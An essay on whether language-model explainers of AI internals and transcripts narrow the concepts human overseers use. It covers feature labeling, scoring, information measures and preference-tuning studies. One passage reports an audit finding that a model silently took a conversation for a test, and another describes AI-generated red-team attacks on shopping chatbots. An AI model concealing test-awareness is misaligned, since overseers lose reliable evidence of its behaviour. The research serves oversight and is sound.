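# Whether AI explainers homogenize the vocabulary humans use to oversee AI

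## What AI explainers are, and what it would mean for them to narrow an overseer's vocabulary

An AI explainer is a language model that people use to describe another model's internals or behavior in words. An overseer is a person responsible for judging whether an AI system is safe and does what it should. Overseers use explainers because a large model has hundreds of thousands or millions of internal parts that might matter, and a deployed one produces more conversations than any team could read. Methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check alone are called scalable oversight, and they usually involve AI help.

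An overseer who relies on an AI explainer learns about one model through another model's words. If the explainer uses few terms, or leaves out the same things every time, the overseer may end up with fewer concepts to think and search with. Policy proposals already address a broader worry about how much AI developers still understand without help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that auditors question a developer's staff about their own contributions and allow no AI assistance during the review. Staff could pass such an audit even if they describe their systems in fewer terms than before.

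Overseers encounter model-written language in four forms. The oldest is the feature label, a short phrase describing what some internal part of a model responds to. The second comes from a newer technique that describes a model's internal state in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe using it to audit Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, when it pointed to cases in which the model took a conversation for a test without saying so. The third form is summaries and scores of transcripts. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built an auditing system for shopping chatbots in which one AI agent reads each finished conversation, names the failure and rates its severity, and another drafts the report. A third agent in that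 system produces the fourth form, tests, by proposing messages likely to make the chatbot fail, such as a request for supplements to replace a mother's blood-sugar medication.

### How a feature gets its label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Early attempts to read activations looked at single neurons, each roughly one position in that list, and worked badly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so one neuron often fires for unrelated things.

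Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to some recurring property of the input. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on the token. Nearly all the f's are zero. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should be, and the finished dictionary contains only unnamed directions. Somebody has to look at the texts on which, say, feature 4,812 is active and decide what to call it.

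Automated interpretability gives that job to a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a feature that responds to Python code for opening, reading and writing files. The software runs a large collection of texts through the model under study and keeps the passages on which the feature is most active. An explainer reads those passages and writes a label, "This feature activates on Python code related to file I/O operations." A simulator, which is also a language model, then receives the label and some new text, without the true activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If the true values on five tokens are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 4, 0 and 7, the correlation is about 0.98 and the label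 passes. With a poor label, the simulator would predict high values on the wrong tokens, and the score would be near zero.

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI applied it to neurons, before SAEs were in common use. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and built each explanation from the 20 that activated the neuron most. A stricter test replaced a neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and measured how far the model's output changed, but it was too expensive to use widely. GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people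 did. Team members noticed early that the labels tended to be too broad. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reported high error rates even among the highest-scoring labels.

Current explainers follow the same basic procedure, but most of its parts have changed. They now mainly label SAE features. Many pipelines have replaced the simulator's token-by-token forecast with detection scoring, in which a model reads the label and predicts whether a given text would activate the feature. Labeling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, put the cost of labeling 1.5 million features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with some $200,000 for earlier methods. Some newer explainers work as agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses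 one agent to extract features and another to explain them, under a coordinator. Others, such as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), have a model put the feature's internal representation into words.

The scores have not become more trustworthy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the explainer and the wording of the label, and found that these choices together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For three of the four scores they tested, the ten best-explained features under two different random draws overlapped no more, or only slightly more, than they would by chance. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has covered what is in the model.

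### Fewer words, fewer concepts, fewer distinctions

"Narrowing a vocabulary" can mean three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others. Suppose four reviewers each write a note on a different transcript, and two explainers then each label all four.

| What the chatbot did | Reviewers' notes | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised a weak essay | flattery | undeserved praise | sycophancy |
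| Praised a weak business plan | buttering up | undeserved praise | sycophancy |
| Accepted a user's false claim about a drug | caving in | false agreement | sycophancy |
| Accepted a user's wrong sum | folding | false agreement | sycophancy |

The reviewers used four expressions for two concepts. Explainer A uses two expressions for the same concepts, so the vocabulary is halved but the overseer loses nothing. In four of the six possible pairs of transcripts, one transcript shows praise and the other shows agreement, and A's labels distinguish them just as the reviewers' notes did. Explainer B's label is true of every transcript, so it doesn't distinguish the transcripts in any pair.

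Even with B, the overseer has not necessarily lost a concept. She may still know that praising bad work differs from accepting a falsehood, and she can sort the transcripts again by reading them. She has lost the concept only if, after enough time with B's labels, it no longer occurs to her to look for false agreement. A distinction can also survive the loss of a concept if other terms together express it. For example, someone with no notion of flattery can still search for praise of work that scored badly.

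Each meaning needs its own measurement. Homogenization is a fall in the number or variety of distinct descriptions in use, relative to a stated baseline. It can be measured by counting, but by itself it shows only that there are fewer words. Testing distinctions requires having people sort things. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Three annotators each worked through 50 features, reading for each one a model-written label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they picked the right text 43.67 times out of 50 on average, where guessing would give 25. Short model-written labels can evidently support fairly fine distinctions, at least between texts that activate a feature and similar texts that don't. Concepts are the hardest to measure, because the test is what an overseer thinks to look for without being prompted.

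### What the worry has to assume

To get from repetitive labels to a blinkered overseer takes four steps, and the worry needs all of them:

1. Explainers describe things with less variety than whatever the overseer would otherwise have used.
2. Different explainers share the same gaps, so that consulting another one does not help.
3. People adopt the descriptions, both in what they write and in what they search for.
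4. What has no name then goes unnoticed.

There are reasons to take each link seriously, but none is conclusive. On variety, Feldhus and Kopf raise a question for future research: whether explainers favor simple labels, such as city names, and miss relations, such as subject-verb agreement. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, observe that the usual way of prompting an explainer often produces labels as uninformative as "variety of words on variety of topics."

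Shared gaps are plausible because so few explainers do the labeling. Barez and colleagues point out that a single explainer can repeat its systematic errors in every description it writes, whereas human investigators err somewhat independently. Feldhus and Kopf tabulate 14 studies with model-written descriptions, ten of which used an OpenAI model. But this doesn't show that Google's or Anthropic's models would have left out different things.

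In an automated workflow, the step from unnamed to unnoticed may depend very little on human psychology, though it sounds like the most speculative of the four steps because people notice things they have no word for all the time. Barez and colleagues suggest letting explainers label features in bulk and having human investigators study the ones whose descriptions look relevant to safety. Investigators might then never see a feature for deceiving users if it was labeled "persuasive text", however rich their own vocabulary. The random spot checks that Barez and colleagues also propose would catch some such cases.

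### The opposite hypothesis, and the choice of baseline

Explainers might instead give overseers concepts they lacked. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons could represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds that many SAE features fit no familiar human category. If an explainer can put even a few of these into words, the overseer's vocabulary grows.

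*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that machine-found concepts can be useful to people. Participants tried to distinguish records from early and late in a model's training, with or without a hypothesis about what had changed. A hypothesis drawn from SAE features and titled "Spheres of Sovereignty" raised their accuracy by 52 points, and another, "Imperial Roleplay," raised it by 35. Of the hypotheses a language model wrote, only one helped. These results suggest that the useful part came from the SAE's learned dictionary, and that a language model did worse when left to choose its own themes.

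Whether AI explainers narrow or widen an overseer's vocabulary depends on what they replace. The obvious comparison is with careful human labels, which also repeat. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports 235 distinct labels among 722 written by human experts. McCann calls this use of one label for many features "descriptive collision" and expects it to be at least as common in model-written labels, but did not test this. Counting repeated model-written labels therefore shows little about narrowing without a similar count for human labels.

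AI explainers also don't always replace human labels. Before free-text explainers, researchers commonly tested a model's internals against a fixed list of properties, and an explainer that can write any phrase is less restricted than that. Most features would otherwise have no label at all, because labeling 1.5 million features at one minute each would take a person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

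### What happened when auditors worked with AI help

Park and colleagues tested their auditing system on people doing something close to an overseer's job. They asked 71 students, most of them new to the work, to find as many failures as they could in a shopping chatbot. Each student had twelve minutes with the AI agents and twelve without, and the order varied between students.

With help, students tried more kinds of attack on average (3.3, compared with 2.5 without it), and the median number of students who tried any given kind rose from 10 to 21.5. As a group they found no new kinds, because the unassisted students had together already covered every category of attack and of failure. Twenty-four participants said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined. Six described being anchored, meaning that what they saw first pulled their later ideas toward it; one began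 writing prompts in the style of the generated ones.

The students mostly accepted the agents' judgments and reports. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Where the detecting agent had flagged a failure, the student's category matched the agent's 96 percent of the time. The agent may have been right in those cases, and the study had no independent judges to check. But some participants complained that the agent flagged harmless conversations, and students rated 43 percent of exchanges as high or critical severity with help, against 14 percent without.

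This is good evidence for the third link, adoption, at least among novices under time pressure. It bears much less on the other three. The students chose from eight kinds of failure, and the researchers sorted attacks into twelve kinds. Both lists were fixed beforehand, so the counts could not show a new concept, and a lost one would have been hard to detect. The researchers also did not compare the wording of the reports, where 150 unedited drafts from one model would be most likely to sound alike. They leave open whether repeated exposure to such suggestions would broaden what a group of auditors covers or make its members search in more similar ways.

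## Theory: how much a short list of labels can distinguish

The worry about narrowing starts from explainers that describe things with too little variety. How much variety an overseer needs depends on how many things she has to tell apart, and McCann offers a way to calculate it. Suppose someone picks one feature at random from an SAE's dictionary and shows her only its label. She then knows something about which feature it is, though perhaps not enough to find it. McCann measures what she has learned in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the candidates in half:

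I(F;A) = H(F) − H(F|A)

Here F is the feature and A is its label, or annotation. H(F) is a reader's uncertainty about the feature before she reads the label. With N equally likely features, it is log₂ N bits, so for eight features it is three bits. H(F|A) is the uncertainty that remains after she reads the label, averaged over all the features. If n features share a label, she still needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. The difference, I(F;A), is the information she gains from the label.

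Take eight features with four labels between them:

| Label | Features with this label | Bits still needed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal text | 4 | 2 | 4/8 × 2 = 1 |
| recipes | 2 | 1 | 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 |
| chess notation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| apologies | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She needs 3 bits to identify a feature, and the labels provide 1.75 on average, leaving her 1.25 short. All four labels may still be accurate. The four legal features do respond to legal text, but she can't tell which of them she has been shown.

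The number of different labels limits I(F;A). Each feature has exactly one label, so the information the label gives about the feature equals her uncertainty about the label before she reads it. That uncertainty is greatest, at log₂ k bits, when all k labels are equally common. Four labels can therefore give at most 2 bits, and these four give less because one of them covers half the features. Four labels would still give at most 2 bits if the dictionary had a million features, although she would then need about 20 bits to identify one.

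### What McCann measured

McCann applied the measure to the 722 expert-written labels mentioned earlier, the largest public set of their kind. They cover features of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of them, or 70 percent. The missing 2.85 bits mean that a label leaves, on average, the equivalent of about seven equally likely features to choose from. 82.1 percent of the features share their label with at least one other feature, and the label "plural nouns" appears 101 times.

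Somewhat more than half of the loss comes from having only 235 labels. They would have supplied 7.88 bits if the experts had used them all equally often. The remaining 1.23 bits of the loss comes from the experts using a few labels very often, with the ten most common covering 38.9 percent of the features.

The measure does not include a feature's layer, which an overseer would usually also know. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 cover features in at least two layers, so label and layer together would identify more features than the label alone. But she could not tell from the layer number how the features differ in what they respond to.

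People wrote all of these labels, so none of this shows that AI explainers reuse labels more than people do. McCann gives two reasons to expect that they do: explainers are given fewer examples of each feature than the experts saw, and pipelines select labels with a score that does not penalize collision. McCann goes further, claiming that the problem must be more severe for machine-written labels "by construction".

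Three-word labels can distinguish more features than even a large dictionary contains, which weakens the argument from construction. The experts' labels average about three words, and McCann takes this brevity to make collision unavoidable. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word strings. If only one in a thousand of them meant anything, that would still leave a billion labels, or about 30 bits, and a dictionary of 10 million features needs about 23. People who keep writing "plural nouns" have other phrases available, but reuse this one out of habit or because it is good enough for their purpose. A language model can write twenty words as easily as three, so it could do better or worse than they did.

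The little evidence on machine-written labels suggests that how specific they are depends on the explainer. *SAEExplainer* compared the similarity of 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the similarity of their labels. On features that had little in common, its labels tended to be more specific than those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Both sets of labels were machine-written, so the comparison can't show whether people would have done better than either.

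### A collection full of plurals

The 722 labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), and the way the researchers chose features explains much of the repetition. They mainly wanted to know how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, not to sample a dictionary. They gave the model pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice between "is" and "are", and kept the features whose effect passed a threshold. The two inputs differ only in grammatical number, so the procedure is bound to select features that respond to number.

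Some of the annotated circuits (a circuit is a diagram of the features behind one behavior) cover four kinds of subject-verb agreement in both models. The rest cover a classifier that guesses professions from biographies and two narrow text-prediction behaviors, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The agreement tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because the circuits for two of them share over 85 percent of their features.

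This is clear from McCann's list of the fifteen most common labels. Thirteen are about singular and plural, and the other two are "she" and "he". By McCann's counts, the thirteen cover 307 features, or 43 percent of the total. Under the formula, they account for about 2.1 of the 2.85 missing bits. So roughly three quarters of the measured loss comes from one topic in grammar, and a random sample of features would presumably have contained far fewer plurals. McCann partly concedes this. The labels resolve 80.9 percent of the maximum for Pythia but only 61.8 percent for Gemma, and McCann attributes most of that gap to Gemma having more features from the same conceptual region.

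The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a whole dictionary, but it may better reflect what an overseer would see in practice. Somebody investigating deception also looks at a cluster of related features rather than a random sample, and related features are the most likely to share a label.

Marks and colleagues also had little reason to keep their labels distinct. They wanted to summarize each circuit by sorting its features into a few roles, such as detecting the number of a noun or the end of a clause. In the full diagrams, they annotated every feature and did not merge similar ones, according to an earlier version of the paper (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Readers can therefore use a repeated label to see which features belong together.

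The experts also noticed distinctions that they left out of their labels. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on features labeled "plural nouns" distinguish those that respond in algebra from those that respond in scientific writing or in several languages. McCann points out that a pipeline that keeps only the headline label discards this information.

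When Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an AI safety community to describe features, the volunteers often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. A different group would have overlooked different things, so a comparison between explainers and "human labels" would depend a good deal on which humans wrote the labels.

### Why the usual score misses collisions

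In detection scoring, the usual check on a label, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. For example, an explainer might give the label "insults" to two features, one that responds to insults in novels and another that responds to insults aimed at a chatbot. A judge model then gets ten passages that activate the first feature and ten random ones. Random passages seldom contain insults, so the judge probably classifies all twenty correctly, and the same goes for the second feature. Both labels would then get perfect scores, but an overseer who wants to study how a model reacts to abuse could not tell from them which feature to watch.

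Detection scoring does give some broad labels lower scores. According to *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on training SAEs more efficiently, the score reflects both precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the judge predicted). If the inactive passages for the first feature had included insults aimed at a chatbot, the judge would have marked them as active and the label would have lost points. Whether a broad label loses points therefore depends largely on how hard the inactive passages are to tell apart from active ones.

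Rating labels for specificity does not solve the problem. *SAEVerbalizer* has a model score labels from 1 to 5 and deduct points when they are too broad. But the model rates each feature's label separately, so it could give "plural nouns" a 5 for each of 101 features.

McCann offers a proof that detection scoring cannot register collision. If two features have the same label and switch on for exactly the same test passages, they get the same score, because the score depends on nothing else. McCann acknowledges that switching on for exactly the same passages is a very strong assumption. Under it, the test contains no on-or-off difference for a better label to describe. The proof does not apply to the two insult features, which switch on for different passages. McCann expects features with the same label to behave similarly enough to get close scores. That is plausible for many of the plurals,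 but the experts' notes on algebra and scientific writing suggest that it won't always hold.

Two features that activate on the same inputs can still differ in how strongly they activate, and a label could describe that difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested how well various scores capture such differences, using 80 artificial features whose correct explanations were known. Each test compared two explanations that agreed on which scenes activated the feature but disagreed on which activated it more strongly. A score that accounts for strength beat on-or-off detection by 0.42 on a measure of correct choices that gives credit for ties. The size of the advantage on real features is unknown, since the experiment selected the cases that on-or-off scoring handles worst.

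McCann's own remedy is discrimination scoring, which tests a label against the feature's neighbors. It works as follows:

1. Find the k features that overlap most with the feature in question. Overlap here means the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each neighbor, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the original feature, and the other activates only the neighbor.
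3. Give a judge model the original feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the right text.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann estimates that scoring a label with eight neighbors and four pairs for each costs roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score. EleutherAI estimates that 1.5 million labels cost $1,300. If a detection score costs the same as a label, scoring a dictionary of 1.5 million features this way would cost about $42,000. A large developer could afford that, but a small research group probably couldn't repeat it often.

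McCann published the procedure without running it on any labels, and the definition has gaps. The two insult features might never be active on the same text, so their overlap would be zero and the procedure would not compare them. Choosing neighbors by the similarity of their directions or labels might lead the procedure to compare them. If features are always active together, there are no pairs to test, so discrimination scoring can't help in the one case that the proof covers. McCann mentions that different ways of choosing neighbors would give different scores, but nobody has checked how much the scores would differ.

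An alternative in the same paper, which needs no new calls to a judge, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. For "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would drop to less than 0.01. However, an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for some of the features, and an overseer would learn nothing from the change. The penalty is also unfair where a model represents the same thing in several layers, a possibility McCann raises, because two features that do the same job should arguably have the same label.

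### Whether existing words can be enough

More specific labels would not satisfy Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind, who argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Because human words stand for human concepts, applying one to something inside a model suggests a match that probably isn't there. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to everything they would call sentiment and to nothing else.

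Their best evidence for the premise comes from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with a move against Lee Sedol and went on to win the game. Researchers later extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond existing human chess knowledge, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. So a machine can have a useful concept that the best human players lack, and people can learn it. It is less clear how far this applies to language models. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their concepts are more likely to resemble ours.

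Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once models surpass people, because a superhuman system by definition does things that people don't yet know how to do. This is their response to the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. If they are right, an explainer that uses only familiar words would become less accurate just as overseers came to depend on it more.

Even so, the thesis does not follow from the premise, because people can describe a concept that has no word by combining existing words. Hewitt and colleagues themselves do this with the Dutch "gezelligheid", which has no English equivalent. They explain it in about a dozen English words as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in company. The translation loses something, but it gives a reader new to the word a fair idea of when to use it.

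An explainer with a small vocabulary can still make fine distinctions if it combines its words in enough different ways, because the limit of log₂ k bits applies to k complete labels rather than k individual terms. For example, an explainer with only 20 terms can produce 8,000 labels if it can use any term in each of three slots, say one for the kind of word, one for the subject matter and one for the effect on the next word. Those labels could carry almost 13 bits, well over the 9.50 needed to distinguish 722 features.

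Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this reply. They accept that natural language may be able to describe any concept, although the description could be long and cumbersome. They still argue that new words save effort. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but conversation would slow down, and she could not go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not support the claim in the paper's title. Convenience still matters to an overseer, who can scan a list of a thousand short labels in an afternoon but is unlikely to read a thousand paragraphs with the same care.

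Another reason not to demand a distinct description for every feature is that distinct labels can be uninformative. Labeling each feature with its serial number would earn a perfect score on McCann's measure, but an overseer would learn nothing about a feature from the label "Feature 4,812". Useful words leave out some detail. Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody needs a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, because it would almost never apply again. A word like "thing" applies everywhere and is too vague to be informative. The words people keep using fall between these extremes, and how specific a label should be depends on what the overseer wants to do with it.

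*Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that judging each feature relevant or irrelevant can provide enough information to correct a biased classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could predict profession from gender alone. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia version named the right profession only 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time. The researchers then judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and switched them off. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect.

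Each feature only needed to be judged relevant or irrelevant. Used as labels, those two judgments would provide 0.68 of the 6.07 bits needed to identify one feature among 67, or about 11 percent. That is far worse than the 722 labels by McCann's measure, but it was enough to remove most of the bias.

It was enough because the researchers knew what the classifier was for and looked at the texts behind each feature before they decided. They note that labels may vary with the task of interest. An explainer that labels a whole dictionary in advance has to choose which details to drop without knowing the task. If it had labeled both the features that respond to "she" and those that respond to "nurse" as "words about people", an overseer who read only the labels could not have told which ones to switch off.

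## Measurements of single models: how preference tuning reduces variety

McCann expects AI explainers to repeat themselves because of the labeling pipeline, but the explainers' training may also contribute. Most explainers are chat models, and the training that turns a language model into a chat model tends to make its answers more alike.

Developers train a chat model in stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, which comes next, raters, who may be people or other models, indicate which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' judgments. Another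 is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model.

The finished model often gives a few typical answers where many would be acceptable, which researchers call mode collapse. For instance, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80 percent of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*. Yang and Holtzman (2025) counted how many continuations are plausible at each step of a text. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives their result as about 12 for base models and about 1.2 for tuned ones.

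### How raters' preferences narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the collapse to the raters. Psychologists have long known that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that they tend to judge it as more truthful. If raters have this "typicality bias", the reward that a model learns from them has two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

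Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. The first term, r_true, is how good the answer actually is. The base model gives this answer with probability π_ref(y|x), which Zhang and colleagues use to measure how typical it is. The weight α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise.

Preference tuning looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It subtracts a penalty for the distance, multiplied by a number β. (The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so people call this the KL penalty.) The best possible model under this rule has a known form:

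π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting the two-part reward turns the bias term into exp(α log π_ref/β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers keep their base-model proportions when there is no bias (γ = 1), but any positive bias raises γ above 1, and common answers then gain at the expense of rare ones.

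Suppose a base model has three equally accurate descriptions of a feature and writes them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring the three probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives shares of about 66, 24 and 11 percent. With γ at 5, the shares would be about 92, 7 and 1 percent.

This also makes different features more likely to get the same label. For example, 100 features might all respond to some kind of legal writing. The base model labels each one "legal text" half the time and otherwise uses one of two phrases that fit only that feature, with the same 30 and 20 percent probabilities as before. If it labels each feature once, it will use "legal text" about 50 times and produce about 51 distinct labels. With γ at 2, those numbers become about 66 and 35. But if the pipeline always takes the most probable label,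 it will label all 100 features "legal text" with or without the bias, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order.

The formula also applies when the less familiar description is better. Tuning rewards quality, so it can make a good but rare label the most likely one. For the model to write the 20 percent label as often as the 50 percent one, the rarer label's advantage in true quality has to be 0.92β without the bias and 1.83β with γ at 2. So the bias matters even when the descriptions differ in quality, and at this strength it doubles the advantage that the less familiar one needs.

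Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. These figures also don't give γ for any real model. The fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and γ also depends on β, which differs between training runs.

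Other researchers attribute more of the loss of variety to the tuning method. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that the KL penalty causes it by making a model overweight majority opinions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that the exponential in the formula can turn a small gap in reward into a strong preference. It is probably rare for two answers to get exactly the same reward, so a model could lose variety even if its raters didn't prefer typical answers.

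Zhang and colleagues' own data suggest that preferences explain only part of the loss of variety. They measured the variety of poems from Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4 percent, the version after SFT 20.8, and the version after DPO 10.8. DPO roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70 percent of the total loss happened during SFT, before preference tuning began.

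### Why chatbots write "delve"

Researchers can also check whether raters' tastes end up in a model by studying the words that chatbots overuse. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept the 50 whose use had grown fastest. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of the 50 words, 21, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", also appeared significantly more often in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

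They found no evidence that the model had copied these frequencies from its training data. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. The words were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in Nigeria. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not published its training data.

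To test the role of model architecture, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share the same architecture. They measured each version's uncertainty per word as it read the abstracts. The base version's uncertainty was about the same on human abstracts (1.62) and ChatGPT's (1.63), while the chat version's was clearly lower on ChatGPT's (0.89) than on human ones (1.05). This suggests that something in the later training caused the difference, but the chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

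A rating experiment meant to settle the matter was inconclusive. Participants in India showed no significant preference for abstracts with the 21 words, and they tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated it with AI. Juzek and Ward also suspected that forcing ChatGPT to include certain words had made some of the abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with better materials. They first compared a base and a tuned version of Llama 3.2 to find words that the tuned version used more often, such as "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the tuned version write hundreds of variants of the same abstracts, and paired variants that contained many of these words with variants of similar length that contained few. After they excluded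 nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the variant with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

This preference is slight, but tuning can magnify it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn choices into rewards, a 52.4 to 47.6 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. If β is 0.1 and the base model would write both variants equally often, the formula predicts that the tuned model will write the wordier-sounding one about 72 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a quick sign of quality.

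There is fairly good evidence that preference tuning changes which words a model uses. This change matters less to an overseer than it may seem, because most of these words are stylistic. For example, an explainer could put "nuanced" in every label and still distinguish all the features.

### Which stage loses the variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared training stages in 7-billion-parameter models tuned to summarize text. Reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did, according to the account by Shypula, Li and colleagues in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). Variety fell both among summaries of the same text and between summaries of different texts. The second loss is closer to the problem with feature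 labels, since a pipeline usually writes one label for each of many features. Most later studies have measured only variety among outputs for the same input.

Newer studies also find that variety falls, but their results differ on when. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After tuning, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

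Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model with several lines trained from the same base model. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
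|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

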